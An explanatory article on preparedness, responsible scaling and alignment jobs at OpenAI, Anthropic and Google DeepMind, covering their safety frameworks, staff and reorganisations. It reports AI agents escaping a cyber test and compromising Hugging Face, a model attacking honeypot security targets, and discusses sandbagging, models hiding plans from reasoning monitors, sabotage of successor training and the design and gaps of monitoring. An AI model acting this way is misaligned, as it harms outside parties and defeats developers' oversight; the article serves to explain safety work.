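# Safety jobs at frontier AI developers: preparedness, responsible scaling and alignment research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

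## What preparedness, responsible scaling and alignment jobs are

Safety jobs at frontier AI developers aim to reduce the dangers of the AI systems that those companies build. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, which can write, code and reason across many subjects. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. The group of frontier developers changes over time. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), an 80,000 Hours career guide whose text dates from August 2024, also lists Meta among the leaders, with Mistral and xAI as contenders.

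Most people at these companies either do capabilities work, which is research and engineering whose main aim is to make models more powerful or useful, or sell and run the products. Safety staff divide roughly by the question they work on. People in preparedness (OpenAI's term) assess how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. People in responsible scaling (Anthropic's term) check whether the company has done what its own written policy requires before it trains or releases a model. Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend, and how to make it do so.

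A developer can have one of these problems without the others. A model with no aims of its own can still be dangerous in the hands of someone who wants a weapon, and preparedness staff are there to catch that. A model too weak to help with any weapon may still lie about having finished a task, which is an alignment problem. If a company releases a harmless model without running the tests it promised, the responsible scaling staff still have a breach to record. Looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists breaches of about this size, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

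### From training to release

A model starts as a large neural network with random weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In pre-training, engineers run the network over a very large amount of text while software adjusts the weights until the network predicts that text well. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, while reinforcement learning does more to shape its behaviour. A particular hazard of reinforcement learning is that the model can learn to get high scores without doing the task.

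OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's path to the public into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what it can reach. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it. The model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

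Alignment researchers start earliest, during training. They test how the model behaves and measure its monitorability, which is how well people or other models can tell from its written reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. OpenAI gives the example of a model that plans to cheat. A monitor can catch the plan if it appears in the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), but has much less evidence if the model leaves it out.

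Preparedness staff test the versions of a model produced during and after training, because they need a model that can already do something. Their safeguards have to be ready before the model reaches people who might misuse it. When a model is due to move from one stage to the next, responsible scaling staff confirm that the tests took place, that a written risk assessment exists and that the right person has approved the move.

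Much of this work has been moving earlier in a model's development, partly because of the risks of internal deployment. A model that writes code inside an AI company has access that no customer would get. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats that setting as the most likely near-term place for sabotage, because a model there could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence on their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly includes a review process before internal deployment. OpenAI had a more direct reason to act earlier, because in July 2026 its agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI now holds that developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

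Its staff have since proposed going further. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those that engineers write in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of those industries.

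### The general form of a safety framework

A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. The frameworks use different terms but have the same basic structure, which is easiest to show with an invented case.

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could let an amateur shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. Staff first write a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the model could lead to that harm. The amateur has to get into the network, lock the records and collect the money without being caught. Interviews with security experts suggest that most amateurs fail to get into the network, so staff test the model on that step.

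The next part is a capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do the dangerous thing. Before the test, the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. Here the threshold is breaking into five of twenty mock hospital networks without expert help. Engineers build the networks and let the model attack them, and it breaks into seven.

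So the company needs safeguards, measures that lower the risk. Common ones are training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, restricting access, and protecting the weights from theft. In this case the developer adds a filter that blocks attack requests and reserves the full model for vetted security firms. Testers then spend two weeks trying to get past the filter. Finally, an executive reads the results and decides whether to release the model, withhold it, or send it back for more work.

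In the text that preceded its third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* worked roughly as follows. A model could go ahead under the existing safeguards if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to put stronger safeguards in place and carry out a follow-up assessment. If Anthropic could not install those safeguards at once, it had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

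Real thresholds are much less precise than five out of twenty. One in Anthropic's current policy covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It is unclear how much help counts as significant, and Anthropic concedes in the same document that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

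A good deal of preparedness and responsible scaling work is judging risk from inconclusive evidence, not just checking a score against a threshold. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it reported that by February 2026 Claude models passed most of the quick biological tests it could run. Its staff could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that a stronger model is available by the time they finish.

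The public sees the results of this work mainly in documents. A system card is a report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. Anthropic also plans to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. These cover its models together and connect the threat models to the safeguards and to an overall estimate of risk.

Anthropic published the first of the three frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original policy's main terms: capability levels with matching safeguards, a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, and a new post of Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its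 Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging the other two "within a few months", though Google DeepMind's framework came eight months later. 80,000 Hours says more cautiously that the policy "seems to have influenced" the others. The order of events is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, since all three companies faced the same public worries in the same year. All three frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frontier developers to publish a framework of some kind. The texts also change often. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, including a complete rewrite that February.

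### Who does what at each company

The same work can have different names at different companies. Someone who wants to test whether models help with biological weapons would look for jobs in Preparedness at OpenAI and on the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic. At Google DeepMind, the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment Team built an early suite of dangerous-capability evaluations alongside its alignment research. A single name can also have broader and narrower meanings. At Anthropic, "responsible scaling" refers both to a whole policy, which includes evaluations, and to the smaller group of people who make sure the company follows it.

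OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that it had disbanded Preparedness, but OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said that the leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The safety teams come under Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which draws on a *Wired* report.

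Late in 2026 the three companies divided the work roughly as follows.

| Company | Team or office | Function | Whom it answers to, or where its work goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness, with leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement | Preparedness | Saachi Jain, head of safety, and above her Mia Glaese |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Review of whether a model's protections are sufficient; the nearest thing to responsible scaling | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
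| OpenAI | Alignment researchers | Alignment research, including monitorability | Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team and other evaluators | Preparedness, though Anthropic does not use the word | System cards and Risk Reports |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer (co-founder Jared Kaplan took the post in 2024) and supporting staff | Responsible scaling | Company leadership; Anthropic must also brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust |
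| Anthropic | Alignment Science | Alignment research | Alignment assessments in system cards and Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment Team | Alignment research and some capability evaluations | Rohin Shah, who leads the team |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who apply the Frontier Safety Framework | Preparedness and responsible scaling | The company's internal governance bodies |

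The oversight entries deserve some caution. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open how many are. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, gained firmer powers only in April 2026. According to Anthropic's record of changes, the trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

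Some safety workers inside these companies are embedded evaluators, who come from independent organisations and use inside access to assess a developer's models or safety practice. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first four partners. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see some of what OpenAI's own researchers see, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Their access depends on what each assessment needs.

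### Job titles, and the jobs left out

A research scientist chooses questions, designs experiments and interprets the results. A research engineer builds what the experiments run on, such as the mock hospital networks in the example above, or software that runs a test ten thousand times and records every answer. Each does a fair amount of the other's work, and many AI companies use one title, member of technical staff, for both. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team thinks of its openings in those terms, though it expects some recruits to lean toward science and others toward engineering. None of these titles is specific to safety. A member of technical staff may work on making a model better at mathematics or on looking for signs that it deceives its users, so an applicant can learn more from the team's name than from the title.

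Under Anthropic's policy, a model can reach the capability threshold for automated AI research by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Program managers schedule evaluations, follow up on overdue results, and make sure that risk assessments reach the people who must approve them early enough to change the plan. They don't run experiments themselves. Responsible scaling depends heavily on them. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it advertised for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work across teams. 80,000 Hours describes jobs at frontier companies in general as highly paid.

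Several related jobs fall outside these three kinds. Content moderators deal with everyday abuse of a product, such as harassment and fraud, which causes real harm but falls far short of catastrophe. Public policy staff deal with governments and legislation. Information security staff protect the company's systems, including the model weights. They belong to a profession with its own training and career path, and they could do most of the same work at a bank. Excluding them is still the hardest choice to defend, because a safeguard on a model does little once somebody has stolen the weights, and 80,000 Hours counts information security among the roles that bear directly on catastrophic risk.

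## Preparedness at OpenAI

OpenAI advertised two preparedness jobs in the winter of 2025–26, one for a researcher and one for the head of the team. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) describes the daily work more concretely. The company wanted research engineers who would each be responsible for a set of capability evaluations and their scientific validity.

A researcher in this job starts from a threat model and designs a test for it, which includes choosing the tasks, writing the marking scheme, building the grader that applies it, and advising on what score should count as a warning. The researcher also has to maintain old tests, because they can go stale or "silently regress". For example, if an update breaks a tool that a model needs for a hacking test, the model will score lower and, unless somebody checks, seem less dangerous than it is.

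The researcher writes up the results in capability reports, evaluation cards and material for system cards, which senior managers must be able to trust during a launch. OpenAI asked for experience in machine-learning engineering or another technical field relevant to AI risk, and a "red-teaming mindset", the habit of attacking a system to find its weak points. It did not ask for a degree in biology or computer security. It restricted the job to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum because the work may involve technology under export controls.

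The head of preparedness has to combine separate tests, threat models and safeguards into one programme. OpenAI's job advert, *Head of Preparedness*, offered a base salary of $555,000 and described the holder as the "directly responsible leader" for all three, in charge of a small team. It asked for deep technical expertise, experience of running rigorous evaluations and the ability to make high-stakes judgements under uncertainty. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned applicants that the job would be stressful and that they would face difficult work from the start.

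Much of the stress probably comes from having to persuade people, because the head of preparedness does not decide whether to release a model. The head also depends on engineers to build the safeguards, product teams to accept a delay or a restricted launch, and enforcement staff to act on the misuse that monitors detect. OpenAI listed all of these groups among the head's collaborators, along with researchers, governance staff and outside partners. It also wanted someone used to "shipping high-quality work on tight timelines". A head who finds a serious danger a week before a launch must convince colleagues who have been working towards that date, and then the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive.

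### The Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets the rules for this work. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if staff can measure it and it could plausibly lead to such harm. The harm must also be one that older tools could not cause in the same way, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories of capability meet these criteria, and each has two thresholds.

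| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | The model finds unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
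| AI self-improvement | The model has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | The model can fully automate AI research; one sign would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

A High model makes an existing danger much worse, while a Critical model creates an unprecedented one. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In April 2025 the company had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so its policy was to "halt further development" at that level until it had.

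Some risks fall outside the three categories. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. The same list includes sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address Californian and European law, but still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The companion document has a risk tier for harmful manipulation, so the company now assesses something close to the persuasion category it had dropped.

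Staff prepare two reports for a determination. They first run automated tests, for which they set warning scores in advance. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats even that result as a lower bound. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or an assessment by outside experts.

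If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They describe each way the harm could still happen, match it to a safeguard, give evidence that the safeguard works, and estimate the remaining risk. The advisory group then recommends deployment, more testing or stronger protection.

The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and it may decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review a decision, and the board can reverse it. Preparedness staff therefore have a formal channel to the person who decides, but they cannot veto the decision.

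OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer.

When this version came out, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged it clearly better than the first, partly because it prominently covered the risks of misaligned models inside the company. The reviewer still found it totally inadequate, especially on misalignment, where the suggested safeguards looked too weak. The reviewer also complained that OpenAI hardly ever said how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism seems right, because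 safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI doesn't quantify that phrase, and its leadership picks the people who interpret it.

### The Hugging Face incident

Most of the framework's safeguards for High models apply at deployment, but in July 2026 models caused harm during a test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation in which models try to develop ways to exploit software flaws, when agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) got out of the test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, also played a key role.

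Such tests are dangerous partly because, to learn what an attacker could get out of a model, staff have to remove the refusals and filters that protect the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that later tests indicated the safeguards on the company's products at the time would have prevented the incident. Without them, safety depended on how well OpenAI isolated and monitored the test.

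The isolation failed, and the monitoring had gaps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that staff had focused their monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which they considered the riskiest activities, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Preparedness staff had a procedure for deciding whether a model was too dangerous to deploy, but OpenAI had been less careful about whether the test used to decide this was safe to run.

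The company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Staff put stronger barriers around code written by models and between risky workloads and the internet. They also removed shared services that an attacker might exploit, and began using OpenAI's own models to attack these defences continuously.

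OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Together, these steps can take an hour, which is a long time for an agent that works much faster than a person. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

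Running a cyber evaluation is now itself a hazardous part of preparedness work. OpenAI's new monitoring covers every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as Sol. In mid-August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, though OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. By November it had cut entire research clusters off from the internet. An evaluator who wants to see how a model behaves on a live website presumably now has to build a copy of the site.

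### The GPT-6 Astra determination

OpenAI was still making these changes when its staff tested Astra, a stronger model that was not involved in the incident. Their evaluations in the first days of August showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on these results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

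At this stage preparedness staff had to supply test results and an expert interpretation of them, which under the framework belong in a Capabilities Report. It was enough that nobody could rule out that Astra was Critical, and staff did not have to prove that it was. OpenAI's rules support acting at that point, because they call for work on safeguards to begin once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

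OpenAI then paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, better protection of the weights, and monitoring of all agentic uses of the model. Staff therefore had to check each activity against the requirements. OpenAI did not say how it divided the work between preparedness and security staff. It promised to give outside testers recommended controls for the riskier evaluations, since they would face the same danger of a model getting out.

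OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some Astra training, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra.

Meanwhile, to gather evidence for a firm decision, staff ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but its training data might have included material about those flaws. So staff built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

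Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it combined new flaws into an attack that got past the built-in isolation and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, it gained full control from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level in any category.

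The published evidence doesn't quite match the written threshold, which refers to exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI described success against one browser and one operating system. It may have had other, unpublished results, and under the framework staff may use judgement as well as scores. The designation brought OpenAI costs and delays, so the company probably didn't overstate the evidence to justify it.

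Before release, staff had to show that Astra's safeguards were good enough for a Critical model. The safeguards had to cover both misuse by people and harmful actions that Astra might take without a malicious user. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), compared with 59% for Sol. Other layers, such as classifiers that scan conversations, would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

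The team based a test for unauthorised actions on the Hugging Face incident. They took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added honeypots, which are tempting targets that test whether a model will attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol, without the safeguards on OpenAI's products, pursued those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, when an automatic reviewer refused Astra permission for an action, Astra did not try to get around the refusal.

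A result of zero is impressive, but staff had built the honeypot test around a failure they already knew about, and OpenAI had trained Astra to stay within its authorised scope. The test is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI fixed that failure than that Astra is safe in unforeseen situations. If Astra could tell that it was in a test, it could have sandbagged, which would weaken the evidence further. OpenAI also planned to release Astra with monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop actions that may be unauthorised.

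Under the release plan, a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities first. People doing defensive security work would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and everyone else would get a more restricted model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Preparedness staff still had to write up the detailed results for the system card, and the company planned to respond to newly discovered jailbreaks around the clock.

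### The unfinished rewrite of the framework

In the April 2025 text of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was probably close to that level, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a rewrite in progress.

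Two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra under the old text. It quoted the April 2025 conditions and linked the designation to the announcement of that version. No replacement seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026, so OpenAI apparently did not meet its own expectation.

This matters because the old text required staff to halt development until OpenAI had specified what safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI set requirements for Astra in August, which arguably met that condition, but they covered only one model and one kind of danger. Its public posts do not state a general standard for the Critical level, so outsiders can read what OpenAI did about Astra but cannot compare it with a standard published beforehand. If staff later face a Critical model in biology, they will have the Astra case to learn from and, unless the text changes first, the same instruction to halt.

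By November OpenAI's practice had moved ahead of the document. It required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, had introduced safety cases, and had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not yet meet its standards. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. They suggested comparing models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. That would be a considerable change for preparedness staff, whose thresholds so far concern particular dangers. Perplexity gives some indication of a model's general strength but does not directly measure whether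 it can help make a weapon.

### Who runs preparedness

The Preparedness team has changed leaders often. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to another research job the following year. His new work concerned AI reasoning, with safety as a related part. Other researchers left the team soon after he moved, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024 and later gave up the post. The newsletter Obsolete reported that his departure became public only weeks afterwards, when he announced on LinkedIn that he was now an intern at OpenAI and building things again.

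OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025 and filled the job in early February 2026 with Dylan Scandinaro. He came from Anthropic, where he had reportedly been on a safety team (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). He had spent less than a year there, after more than two years as a product manager at Google DeepMind. Altman called him by far the best candidate and promised to work with him on changes "across our entire company". Scandinaro wrote of risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" in a post quoted by The Decoder (*OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

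He had been in the job for about five months when OpenAI merged safety and research under Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, whose responsibilities as head of safety systems included preparedness evaluations, announced in July that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff about the merger. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a *Wired* report, describes it as the second such merger in less than two years.

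Chen's reason for the plan, as quoted by Engadget, was that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The plan became public before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so it was probably not a response to the public reaction to the incident.

Whether OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team at the end of that month is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that the team's responsibilities went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* noted that this came only days after the company disclosed the incident. Constantin (2026) added OpenAI's denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, which was based on the newspaper's account, and acknowledged that she should have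 sought comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

Both accounts describe the work as divided among leaders for different risks, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The accounts differ on whether those leaders and their staff still form a team. An organisation chart might settle that, but OpenAI has not published one.

Dividing the work makes sense because biological and cyber risks require different expertise, and a specialist is better able than a generalist to notice that a test is too easy. Specialists who work beside the people building a model may also hear about a new ability months before the formal evaluation. If Chen is right, they can then influence the model while it is still easy to change.

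The main drawback is that no one now oversees all of preparedness as a full-time job. OpenAI made the case for such a role in December 2025, when it advertised for one leader to make all the evaluations, threat models and safeguards fit together. Some dangers span several risk categories. The Preparedness Framework had warned that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy could get past sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. Separate leaders might also apply different standards of proof, or each assume that another was dealing with sandbagging. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group can still compare the leaders' work, but Jain also has to run the rest of safety, and the group mostly sees reports that others have written.

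The Astra determination is some evidence that the function survived the reported split, since OpenAI reached it within about five weeks and slowed its own development in the process. However, it concerned a cyber risk and came straight after a cyber incident, when the whole company was paying attention. A less visible problem that fell between two specialists' areas would be a harder test of the new arrangement.

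It is not clear whether Scandinaro kept the title of Head of Preparedness. According to press reports in August, he was turning to the implications of AI that can improve itself. Self-improvement is one of the three tracked categories, so he may be the leader for that area whom OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned but did not name.

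## Responsible scaling at Anthropic

Anthropic set up a Responsible Scaling Team in 2024 to carry out its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's job adverts show how the work has developed since.

The team had a wide remit at first. Anthropic's job posting *Head of Responsible Scaling* describes a manager for capability evaluations, safeguards, policy drafting and risk management. The manager would also deal with outside testing bodies and governments, and forecast how AI and its risks would develop. Anthropic asked for experience in machine learning and a record of leading projects across several teams.

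The evaluations manager had a more technical job. Anthropic's *Evaluations Manager, Responsible Scaling Team* requires at least four years in technical fields and the ability to make technical judgement calls. The manager would develop threat models with the Frontier Red Team, agree with engineering leads on what testing software to build, and turn the results into recommendations. Engineers would presumably write most of the code, but the manager would need to know enough to judge whether a test was sound.

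Anthropic wanted a risk manager trained in systems safety engineering, which studies how accidents arise from the way people, machines and rules interact. Experience in AI safety was welcome but optional. The risk manager would test the company's procedures, partly through fire drills. In a drill, staff might pretend that an evaluation had found a dangerous ability in a model two days before its launch, and check whether the news reached someone who could stop the launch.

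In January 2026, Anthropic advertised for a *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, seeking a "pragmatic generalist" who could write clearly, help analyse risks and suggest improvements to the policy. In July it used the same title for a more administrative job, which called for at least eight years of running compliance or governance programmes in which a missed step had real consequences outside the organisation. The top of the salary range was $235,000, down from $285,000 in January. The July advertisement may have been for a second, narrower post rather than a change to the first.

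The program manager in the July advert keeps a record of every model and what the policy requires for it. Before a launch, they collect the safeguard and security reviews and point out gaps early enough to fix them. They also take Risk Reports from evaluation to publication and policy revisions through board approval.

The deadlines can easily overlap. Each Risk Report must describe Anthropic's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. Staff also have 30 days to publish an analysis if they decide that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any the company has publicly analysed. A program manager who learns of such a model while preparing a Risk Report could have two documents due in the same month that depend on the same experts.

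Neither program manager advert required machine-learning engineering, but Anthropic wanted someone who could read a technical evaluation, ask the right questions and write a short memo that executives could base a decision on. The teams that build the tests and safeguards have most of the machine-learning skill. The responsible scaling staff need enough of it to notice when those teams' evidence does not support their conclusion.

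### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer must put the policy into practice. Under the current text, the officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy models, interpreting the policy, proposing changes to it, and making sure the work has enough resources. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it. This gives the officer more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

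Anthropic does not specify in the policy whom the Responsible Scaling Officer reports to. Staff must be able to take complaints to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, which suggests that the post is very senior. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took it over from Sam McCandlish in October 2024, as reported in *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*. Anthropic does not seem to have announced a successor. A co-founder can get colleagues to take the policy seriously, which a newly hired compliance manager probably can't. He presumably also has a large financial interest in the company, which Anthropic forbids for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports.

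Employees who suspect a breach can report it anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, but a report about the officer must reach at least one board member. Anthropic promises to investigate each report, protect the person who made it from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. The company must notify the board promptly if a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk.

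AIWI, a whistleblowing organisation, examined the first public version of these rules. It found that Anthropic took anonymous reports through an outside tool, NAVEX, and that people at partner research and evaluation organisations also seemed able to use the channel. It stressed that the rules cover only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had other, unpublished policies for illegal conduct and other wrongdoing.

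In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised version with more channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach. The informal route may prove more useful, because much of the policy depends on phrases such as "strong argument", and an employee may be uneasy about a decision without knowing whether it breaks a rule.

### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still implied the original pledge to pause, as it committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in its February 2026 rewrite of the policy.

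The earlier versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic has applied ASL-3 to relevant models since May 2025. ASL-3 includes classifiers that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and security against theft of model weights by non-state attackers. ASL-4 would have added protection against states, but Anthropic never fully defined it.

The new policy separates measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry. The two sets differ most for a model that can automate AI research. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic now recommends roughly that level of protection for the industry. At this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records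 of all critical AI development, assess the model's alignment and publish the results.

Anthropic also has to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but the company promises to report openly on whether it meets them, and to try not to weaken a goal just because it has proved too hard. By April 2026 it had met two goals, which were to launch its security research projects and to finish an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards. Both are fairly easy goals. A harder one is to find jailbreaks internally more effectively than the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme.

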